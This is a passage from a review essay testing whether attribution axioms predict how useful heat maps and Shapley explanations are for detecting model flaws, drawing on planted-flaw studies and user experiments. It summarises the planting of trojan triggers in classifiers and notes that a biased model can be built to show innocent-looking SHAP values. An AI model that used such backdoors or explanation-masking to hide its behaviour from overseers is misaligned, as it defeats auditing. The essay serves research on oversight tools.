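| IG, moving the activations | 0.095 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

Moving the inputs beats plain attribution patching on the performance ratio in all 11 cases, the clearest win for IG in these comparisons. For the sentence task on Gemma-2 2B, the ratio rises from 1.29 to 3.20. On distance, it wins four cases, ties four and loses three. Moving the activations has a worse average distance than plain attribution patching, mostly because of two poor results on science questions with Llama.

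The variant without completeness does better on both averages, so the prediction fails. The complete variant does better on the known circuit, and this result deserves some weight because it comes from the only test with a definite right answer. But that test uses a single small model, and a version of plain attribution patching that replaces activations with their averages scores 0.78 on it, close to the complete variant's 0.81. Mueller and colleagues explain the benefit of IG by its closer approximation to activation patching and do not appeal to completeness.

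Better approximation can't be the whole explanation either. Exact activation patching had the best distance for the sentence task on GPT-2, at 0.02, but on Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, compared with 0.02 for moving the inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-2.5 result may be because they could run the exact method on only a smaller number of examples. They also note that the method tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. If two connections do the same job, removing just one has no effect, just as leave-one-out gives zero to both copies of a duplicated feature.

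The choice of baseline changed the distance more than using IG did. Attribution patching had a mean distance of 0.075 when the baseline was activations from the second prompt, and 0.191 when it was average activations. Some of this gap is built into the test, which also uses the second prompt to replace whatever lies outside the circuit. Even so, for someone who wants a more faithful circuit, choosing a good second prompt is a better first step than trying to satisfy completeness.

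### Implementation invariance and relevance propagation

Circuit analysis is a poor test of implementation invariance because its purpose is to learn how a particular network computes its output. The axiom matters more when layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns credit to the words of a prompt. A transformer's attention layers multiply attention weights by values, and both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the credit for each product between them.

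Suppose the rule splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), if the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the rule gives x₃ half of the credit and the other two features a quarter each. If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), x₁ gets half instead. With ten factors multiplied in sequence, the last gets 1/2 and the first 1/512, although the function is symmetric in all ten. The attributions still add up to the output, so a completeness check would not detect the problem. This violation could mislead an overseer about which word matters most, unlike the 2017 DeepLIFT example, where both networks produced the same ranking.

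Leave-one-out gives every factor the same score here, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. IG, the Shapley value and gradient times input also give the factors equal scores. Gradient times input matches leave-one-out exactly whenever the function is linear in each feature separately and the baseline is zero. The axiom explains the difference in this example, because the error comes only from the order of the multiplications.

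However, implementation invariance does not predict in general which method will agree with leave-one-out. IG satisfies the axiom, but in the earlier example of x₁²·x₂ it gives the features unequal shares, although removing either one reduces the output to zero. Changing the LRP rule to treat the attention weights as constants and send all the credit through the values can change the attributions a great deal, but the rule still violates the axiom because the result depends on how the network computes the product. Neither LRP rule is implementation invariant, so if one matches leave-one-out better than the other on a real transformer, the reason must be how it handles the attention weights.

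## Tests with flaws planted in classifiers

Two attribution methods can agree about a model and both be wrong, so researchers can test methods on a fault they created themselves. They train a classifier to rely on something it should not, such as a watermark, compute heat maps with many methods, and score how clearly each map shows the fault. If the axioms predict success, the methods that satisfy them should score highest.

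The methods in these studies differ mainly in completeness and implementation invariance, so the tables below mark those two axioms. Any method that uses only a model's outputs or gradients is implementation invariant, because networks that compute the same function have the same outputs and gradients. Methods that use special rules to pass credit back through the layers, such as LRP and guided backpropagation, generally lack this property. LRP is roughly complete, because its rules preserve the total credit from layer to layer, except for the part absorbed by the network's bias terms.

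### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) planted a crude fault by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output down to the input. If a method is useful for debugging, its heat map should change a great deal once the network has lost what it learned. They tested a large network that classifies everyday objects and small ones that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

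| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Heat map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | changes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two) | no | no | hardly changes |

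In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. IG's maps for these networks still showed the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake them for maps of a sound network.

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM both fail implementation invariance, but guided backpropagation did worst on the test and Grad-CAM passed, so failing the axiom did not reliably predict failing the test. The axiom requires a method to produce the same map for any two networks that behave identically, whereas passing the test requires the map to change when the network's behavior does. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all, therefore satisfies the axiom. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar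 to some heat maps, especially those of guided backpropagation.

The axioms themselves explain why the object stays visible in IG's maps. Take a linear model of four pixels, two black (0) and two white (1), with a black baseline. If the trained weights are (2, −1, 3, 1), IG gives (0, 0, 3, 1). If random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 1.5) replace them, IG gives (0, 0, −2, 1.5). One sign has flipped, but only the white pixels light up in either map, so the outline of the object survives. The gradient is simply the list of weights and shows no outline. As noted earlier, all methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy agree on a linear model, so they all behave like IG here. (Gradient times input does too, without being complete in general.)

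An overseer who looks at the signs of the attributions would notice the damage. The rank correlation between IG's maps from before and after the randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues had randomized the top layers. It stayed high only when they ignored the signs, which many heat maps don't show.

Completeness had little chance to help in this test. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which discards the sum of the attributions. They argue that a viewer could not see that sum in a picture anyway. Most of the scores in the later studies also do not depend on a map's overall scale.

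Whether guided backpropagation passes the weight test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determines the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight that object, and their maps look different from those of a random network, so both pass. The paper concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer either method.

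### Backgrounds and hospital tags

A random network is easy to recognise because its predictions are useless. Faults that leave accuracy intact are more dangerous, such as the reliance on sky in the bird classifier from the first section. In that 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals. They then measured how visually similar each method's maps were to two masks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random noise scores almost 0. The first mask covers the whole background evenly. The second weights the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal.

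| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Even mask | Method's own mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, preset rules | roughly | no | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | roughly | no | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Expected Gradients | yes | yes | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | no | yes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
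| Deconvolution | no | no | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LIME | no | yes | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | yes | yes | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | no | yes | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | no | yes | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Neither axiom predicts how the methods rank in this table. IG scores highest on the even mask, but it beats gradient times input by only 0.01, and each score has a standard error of about 0.02. KernelSHAP, which also satisfies completeness, ties with guided backpropagation on the even mask and comes last on the other. The choice of mask affects the ranking far more than either axiom does. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, has nearly the worst score on one mask and the best on the other.

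The masks may also be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify accurately from either the animal alone or the background alone. The 97% figure shows that the background is enough for the network, but the network may still use the animal. A method that attributes some importance to the animal may therefore be correct and still lose points.

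The methods did worse, and more clearly so, on mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared each image's maps under the wrong and the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so no method, complete or not, gave much sign of the error. They also repeated the test of re-initialising weights, and found that methods which keep only positive signals as they pass back through the network were unaffected by changes to its higher layers.

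The 2022 study of unknown spurious signals compared a model that relies on the planted signal with one that doesn't, which the background test had not done. The next table averages the published scores for hospital tags over three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knees and recognising dog breeds. The first score should be high and the other three low.

| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Match with tag, spurious model | Match with tag, sound model | Similarity of the two models' maps, no tag | Similarity of the two models' maps, with tag |
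|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Guided backpropagation, the method without axioms, is best at pointing to a tag that the model uses, but it is also the most likely to raise a false alarm. As in the weight test, its maps change less than the others' from one model to the next. The difference between the first two scores is more useful to an overseer than either score alone, because it measures how much the map changes when the model starts to rely on the tag. Guided backpropagation also has the largest difference, 0.13, followed by IG at about 0.10, SmoothGrad at 0.06 and the gradient at 0.04. IG's lead over the gradient is some support for the axioms, but most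 of that lead comes from the hand X-rays. On the dog breeds, the gradient's map matched the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the spurious model (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can warn an overseer who has no tagged images. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the maps of the spurious and the sound model differ even on images without the tag. On those images, the similarity between the two models' maps is about 0.37 for every method except guided backpropagation, and they treat similarities between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak. But to treat this difference as a warning, an overseer would need a sound model for comparison and would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ. Even then, the maps would not identify the tag, because it isn't in the images.

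Stripes gave similar results to tags. When the planted signal was a slight blur of the background, all four methods worked poorly, even for an overseer who knew about the blur. The study also tested a tool that measures a model's reliance on concepts the user supplies. It detected tags and stripes with fewer false alarms, but also missed the blur.

### Labels that force the model to use the flaw

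To remove doubt about what the model uses, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network could then do better than chance only by using the alteration. About 70 of the 100 networks they trained reached 95% accuracy, and for these nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered region.

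No method came close to that consistently. SHAP did best of the five, placing 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. SHAP is the only complete method of the five (the others are the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME), so this is the clearest win for a complete method in these tests. But completeness probably doesn't explain the result, because the score adds up absolute values and completeness constrains only the signed sum. For example, two irrelevant pixels with attributions of +5 and −5 cancel out in a completeness check, but they add 10 to the attribution outside the region.

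SHAP's success was also mostly limited to watermarks. As a network learns to use an alteration, the attribution given to the alteration should rise with the network's accuracy, and it did so reliably only for SHAP on watermarks. Even there, SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, although the networks relied on small ones just as much. Methods did worse when the correct classification depended on a watermark being absent. LIME, for instance, can cover a watermark to test its effect, but it cannot add one where there is none.

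In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared the maps directly with Shapley's axioms. They kept each original label with probability r, so the bird became informative again as r rose from 0.5 to 1. The players are now the alteration and the rest of the image, and the value function is accuracy. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the alteration, and at most r with only the rest of the image. The alteration therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second, which averages to at least (1.5 − r)/2. Since the total to be shared is 0.5, the alteration should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r = 0.8.

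As r rose, SHAP's attributions fell for watermarks, as expected, but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that many heat maps are inconsistent with commonly accepted axioms. But SHAP's mismatch need not mean that an axiom has failed, because SHAP divides up the model's output on one image, while the formula divides up accuracy over many images. These are different games, so Shapley's axioms can hold in both and still give different shares.

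They also tested language classifiers on beer reviews in which only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. People sometimes read attention weights as attributions, but only 8.6% of the total weight fell on these articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

### Trojans and the edge detector

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, a network might label anything with a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object such as a fork. Planting each one took only one altered training image in every 3,000, or one in 1,500 for the ordinary objects.

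They tested 16 attribution methods on the patches, since a patch has a definite location. For 100 images that contained a patch, they measured the correlation between each heat map and the patch's outline, on two networks. Only occlusion consistently beat their baseline, an edge detector. The table sorts the 15 methods they name, and a method counts as complete if its exact version is complete.

| Compared with the edge detector | Complete, at least roughly | Not complete |
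|---|---|---|
| Consistently better | none | occlusion |
| Modestly better on average | Shapley value sampling | gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation |
| No better on average | IG, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, KernelSHAP, LRP | gradient times input, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM |

Five of the nine incomplete methods beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the six complete ones. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both approximate the Shapley value, but only one of them beat the edge detector, so the way they approximate it mattered more here than the axioms they share.

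Implementation invariance predicts the results better. All six methods that beat the edge detector satisfy it, and none of the five that violate it (DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM) did so. But four other methods, including IG, satisfy the axiom and did no better than the edge detector. Five of the six successful methods also work by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Such methods are automatically implementation invariant, and they are well suited to finding a patch whose removal changes the answer. Occlusion in particular slides a square over the image, and the triggers were 64-by-64-pixel squares. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion tends to miss very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together.

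All of these methods start with an image containing the trigger, which an overseer rarely has. Feature synthesis tools instead generate images or patches from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. They showed the results to 1,000 people, with 100 seeing each tool's results and another 100 seeing the results of all the tools combined. Each person was asked to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

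The best tools searched for patches that change the network's answer on many different images, or for natural photographs that affect the network in the same way. None of the nine tools helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools do more with less than attribution methods. However, the two groups' scores are not directly comparable, because attribution methods were scored by correlation with an outline and synthesis tools by people's answers.

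### Bright pixels and learned features

If an edge detector can match most attribution methods, the methods may be responding to the picture more than to the network. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience*, using a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In a second version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in a third, it didn't appear at all.

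The two groups of networks learned to treat the watermark differently. Those trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.92 on images similar to their training data, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Those trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 on every kind of test image. An overseer would want heat maps to distinguish the two groups.

Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 for test images with a watermark and about 1 for those without, regardless of what the network had learned. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains. The first figure covers all three groups of networks, and the second covers only the first two.

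| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Watermark in the test image | Watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | yes | yes | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | roughly | no | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | roughly | no | 54% | 3% |
| Deconvolution | no | no | 45% | 2% |
| Edge filter | no | yes | 39% | 0% |

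Clark and colleagues infer that attributions depend mainly on what stands out in the test image and are largely independent of the model. The second claim is too strong. The methods attributed the most to watermarks in networks trained without them, which Clark and colleagues count against the methods. But the AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87, and even to 0.85, when watermarks appeared in the test images. The unfamiliar mark changed their outputs, so a faithful method should highlight it. A network that has seen watermarks on both classes may also use those pixels to subtract the mark from the animal underneath. The comparison between the first two groups is stronger evidence against the methods, because the maps were so similar even though the networks differed greatly in how much they relied on the watermark as a clue.

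Much of the effect depends on how colours are coded as numbers. Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with white coded as 0 and black as 1. The pictures were the same and accuracy barely changed, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present. So did IG for two of the three groups of networks. The four-pixel model behaves in the same way. IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. Reversing the scale changes a zero baseline from black to white, so a bright watermark is now close to it. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by this distance, still highlighted the watermark.

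In a second experiment, on the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles, deconvolution was again the exception. It responded to changes in lightness only when lightness had predicted the class in training, which is what an overseer would want. The other methods simply gave lighter images more attribution to lightness.

A better baseline would remove this problem for IG. If the baseline is the same photograph without the watermark, every pixel outside the mark gets zero attribution, and the attributions inside it add up to the change in output that the mark causes. Completeness is then useful only to an overseer who already knows about the watermark and could measure that change by querying the model directly.

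The best evidence in IG's favour comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They trained image classifiers to give a chosen answer whenever a white square appeared in the corner, and saved copies of the network during training. For a fixed image with the square, the probability of the chosen answer rises from copy to copy, so more of the square should fall among the 10% highest-scoring pixels. They rated each method by the correlation between these two trends. In a second test they revealed the square bit by bit, and in a third they checked whether each method's maps settle as ordinary training does.

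The best three of the ten methods were IG, occlusion, and a variant of IG that squares the attributions and averages them over noisy copies of the image. Over the three tests, IG averaged 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on small colour photographs. Occlusion averaged 0.75 and 0.71, and the IG variant averaged 0.86 and 0.71.

Brightness cannot explain the first test's result, because the image stays the same while the network changes. So IG responds to what a network learns. This is compatible with the 2% in the watermark study, since a correlation can be high even if the attribution changes very little in size.

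These results also don't show that completeness explains IG's success. KernelSHAP is complete too, and it was one of the two worst methods on the largest of the three image data sets, because sampling subsets works badly with so many pixels. The squared variant isn't complete, but it did better than IG. He and colleagues then planted a background flaw by always showing aeroplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom. The network was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% on the objects alone. The squared variant's similarity to the background mask was 0.81, compared with 0.25 for IG. IG had scored 0.70 in another laboratory's similar test with birds and dogs. The difference between IG's two scores is larger than the differences between most methods tested in the same laboratory.

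### Text with nothing to find

A method can also fail by showing a pattern where there is none. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested for this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), using two language models, BERT and its successor ModernBERT. They trained both on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random commas and full stops, with random labels. No position or token carries information, so over many sequences a method's top-scoring token should appear equally often in every position. The table shows how far each method departs from this, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, averaged over three data sets and both models. All six methods are implementation invariant.

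| Method | Complete? | Position bias | Token bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | no | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| IG times input | probably | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| PartitionSHAP | yes | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LIME | no | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| IG | probably not | 0.13 | 0.09 |

IG appears twice because Kamp and colleagues tested it with and without multiplying by the input. The usual formula already includes a similar multiplication, so the version without it is presumably the averaged gradient, which is not complete. If so, these two rows are a rare comparison of methods that differ in little besides completeness, and the complete one is more biased. Averaging the gradient helps, but multiplying by the input undoes part of the benefit.

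A model trained on random labels may still favour certain positions, so some of this bias could come from the models. But the methods disagree about the same models, so the rest must come from the methods.

The plain gradient's poor results did not carry over to natural text. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each describe a cause and effect, put them in all six orders, and checked which sentence contained the top-scoring word. IG was the most biased method for BERT. For ModernBERT, it was PartitionSHAP, with a bias of 0.11 compared with 0.01 for LIME.

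### Protected attributes

A bias audit looks for reliance on attributes such as race or sex, rather than on the watermarks, patches and punctuation that are convenient to plant. Zhou and colleagues' procedure could be applied to loan data by shuffling the approvals and then making them follow gender, so that any accurate model has to use it. Gender is a single column rather than thousands of pixels, so brightness would not interfere. If the model uses nothing else, the dummy and completeness axioms guarantee that gender receives the whole difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. The test would be almost too easy, except for applicants whose gender matches the baseline, for whom gender would receive zero attribution.

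It is harder to decide whether the reliance is unfair. Suppose an exam overstates one group's ability by 2 points, and a model corrects for this by computing exam − 2·g, where g is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. For a member who scores 10, with a baseline of zero, IG and the Shapley value both attribute 10 to the exam and −2 to the group. An auditor who flags the −2 and has the developer delete g would restore the unfair advantage. Clark and colleagues make the same point about predicting reoffending, where a model may use race or sex only to remove their influence on the other features. The attributions are correct in such a case, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether the model is correcting a bias or discriminating.

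A developer who wants to hide discrimination can also build a biased model whose SHAP values look innocent.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws are usually stronger than natural ones. The 85% threshold in the 2022 study, for example, excluded models that relied on the signal only a little. Casper and colleagues' patches worked on 92% to 98% of images, whereas their ordinary objects, which they consider the most realistic triggers, worked on 31% to 43%. They suspect that this greater strength makes trojans easier to find than real bugs.

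Planted flaws are often more visible than natural ones. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate the scores of methods that only highlight whatever stands out, and they call for planted features that blend in. Overseers need the most help with flaws they would not notice on their own, and the results with the blurred background suggest that attribution methods are weakest on these flaws.

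Planted flaws can also be so unrealistic that they make a test unfair. Training on natural data wouldn't lead a network to treat a picture of a clownfish as a sign of an albatross, and no natural data set labels birds at random so that only a watermark matters. In real data, a network may rely partly on a shortcut and partly on legitimate features. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is then no standard answer for how much attribution the shortcut should get. Casper and colleagues are also unsure how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Tests on ordinary trained networks avoid artificial flaws, and in such tests Bilodeau and colleagues found that every method performed near chance on some questions. Language models with implanted behaviours raise the same worry about realism.

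Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before examining the real model, a developer should train another one that is certain to rely on a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights that feature. A hospital worried about scanner marks could plant a faint one in its own X-rays and try IG with two or three baselines. If the method failed this test, the hospital would have a good reason not to rely on it, whichever axioms it satisfies, though passing would not prove that the method will find a mark nobody has thought of.

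## Experiments with people who use the explanations

Even when a heat map highlights the right region, a person still has to draw the right conclusion from it, and researchers rarely check whether people do. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that ran a study with people. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had already complained that researchers often proclaim interpretability "axiomatically without evaluation". They meant that researchers take interpretability for granted, not that they rely on axioms like Shapley's, but the complaint also applies to a method justified mainly by a uniqueness theorem.

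### Eight Shapley values on the same screen

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions with Shapley values than without an explanation. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on card fraud, credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. They saw the model's risk score and the raw data for each case. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They marked each case as risk or no risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

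Only the attributions changed, while the layout stayed the same. They came from eight versions of the Shapley value that fill in absent features differently. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the baseline. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is showing no explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average rating.

| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
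|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | the average value | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | a random value from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | values drawn together from the data | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | values drawn from the data one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
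| Counterfactual | values from an altered case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For the zero baseline, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If participants decided 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, that range would mean 74% to 86% with one. The model's errors had a much larger effect. The further its score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19), which suggests that they largely followed the score.

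Replacing a zero baseline with the average roughly doubled the odds that a participant called the explanation clear. This may be because a zero baseline compares a loan applicant with someone whose age and income are both zero. Participants also took 16% longer on a typical case with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

Confidence rose most with the conditional version. Its odds ratio of 1.58 means that someone who would otherwise feel strongly confident in half of the cases would feel that way in about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" raised confidence, but for four of the eight versions the increase is within the margin of error. They see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Accuracy did not measurably fall, so the results are a warning sign but do not demonstrate harm. The extra confidence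 would do harm if it led an analyst to close a case that a less confident colleague would have passed on for a second opinion.

All eight versions satisfy Shapley's axioms, each for its own value function. The axioms therefore do not determine how clear an explanation is or how confident it makes people. But the study cannot show that the axioms are useless to a reader, because it included no method that lacks them. It also included no random explanation, so any bar chart might have raised confidence as much. Testing the same screens with random bars and with the Banzhaf value, which drops only completeness, would help answer both questions.

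The attributions participants saw were also approximations. To compute them within milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values, with only a mild penalty for violating completeness. The network picked the same top feature as a long KernelSHAP run in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, the two that raised confidence the most. The researchers attribute the differences between versions to their definitions rather than to approximation errors, which is hard to accept for the conditional and counterfactual versions. Participants could not have noticed a violation of completeness, because they saw only four of as many as 54 attributions.

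Automatic scores predicted people's reactions no better than the axioms did. The filtered conditional version best identified features that quickly restore the model's confidence when added back, and it concentrated its attributions on the fewest features. But participants tended to find it confusing.

### Predicting what a model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared IG with methods that lack its axioms. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and had about 240 usable participants in each. Participants studied images with a network's answers and heat maps, then predicted the network's answers for new images without heat maps. They did this in three rounds, each with five images to study and seven to predict.

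The task closest to oversight used a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The network was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the animals did not help. In the other tasks, participants had to work out how a network distinguishes two families of similarly shaped leaves, and why another network confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

Each score in the table is participants' accuracy with a method divided by their accuracy without an explanation, combined over the three rounds. An asterisk marks scores significantly above 1.

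| Method | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | no | yes | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | no | yes | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
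| Map that ignores the network | no | yes | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, which satisfies neither axiom, best exposed the network's reliance on background. By the last round, its users predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 73% for users of IG and 63% for people without explanations. On the leaves, however, Grad-CAM did not significantly help. So neither axiom predicts which method a person should use for a given task.

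IG scored higher than gradient times input in all three tasks, but this could be because IG averages the gradient over many points rather than because it is complete. SmoothGrad also averages gradients and isn't complete, and it scored slightly higher than IG in both tasks where explanations helped. These small differences between methods may be chance, since Colin and colleagues tested each method only against no explanation.

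No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears, the network might be responding to their size, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that heat maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. The correlation is strong, but the data come from only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. They also scored the methods with the common pixel-removal test, but the scores correlated only weakly with usefulness and, if anything, negatively.

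### Choosing the better of two models

In a different oversight task, Dinu and colleagues asked 796 people to pick the more accurate of two models that predict Airbnb prices in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the first was the right choice. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance from SHAP, a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or a random number generator used as a placebo. Some worked with 19 numerical features, and others with a larger set that included categorical features, which Dinu and colleagues call the sparse set.

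| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5% is the best result for an axiomatic explanation in this experiment, more than nine points above the placebo. On the 19 numerical features, SHAP's lead over the placebo is only three points, and both linear models did better. Ridge regression was the best of the four explanations on those features but the worst on sparse data, where people did worse with it than with random bars. Dinu and colleagues conclude that attributions were of marginal use overall and sometimes led to worse decisions.

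The placebo was an important control because a useless explanation would otherwise have looked helpful. Participants shown random bars should choose correctly about 50% of the time, but on sparse data they did so 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown, which would have been correct in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten others.

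The experiment can't show that SHAP succeeded because of its axioms. The linear explanations were of linear models, while SHAP was used to explain a different kind of model, so the explanation method and the model both changed. The choice of example also affected people's success more than almost any other factor, usually including the explanation method.

### Heat maps against similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, or a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the network. Others saw a simpler aid, the three most similar training images with the same label.

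| Shown in addition to the confidence score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, similar images worked significantly better than Grad-CAM, which was hardly better than the map that ignores the network. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar images averaged 77% and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68%.

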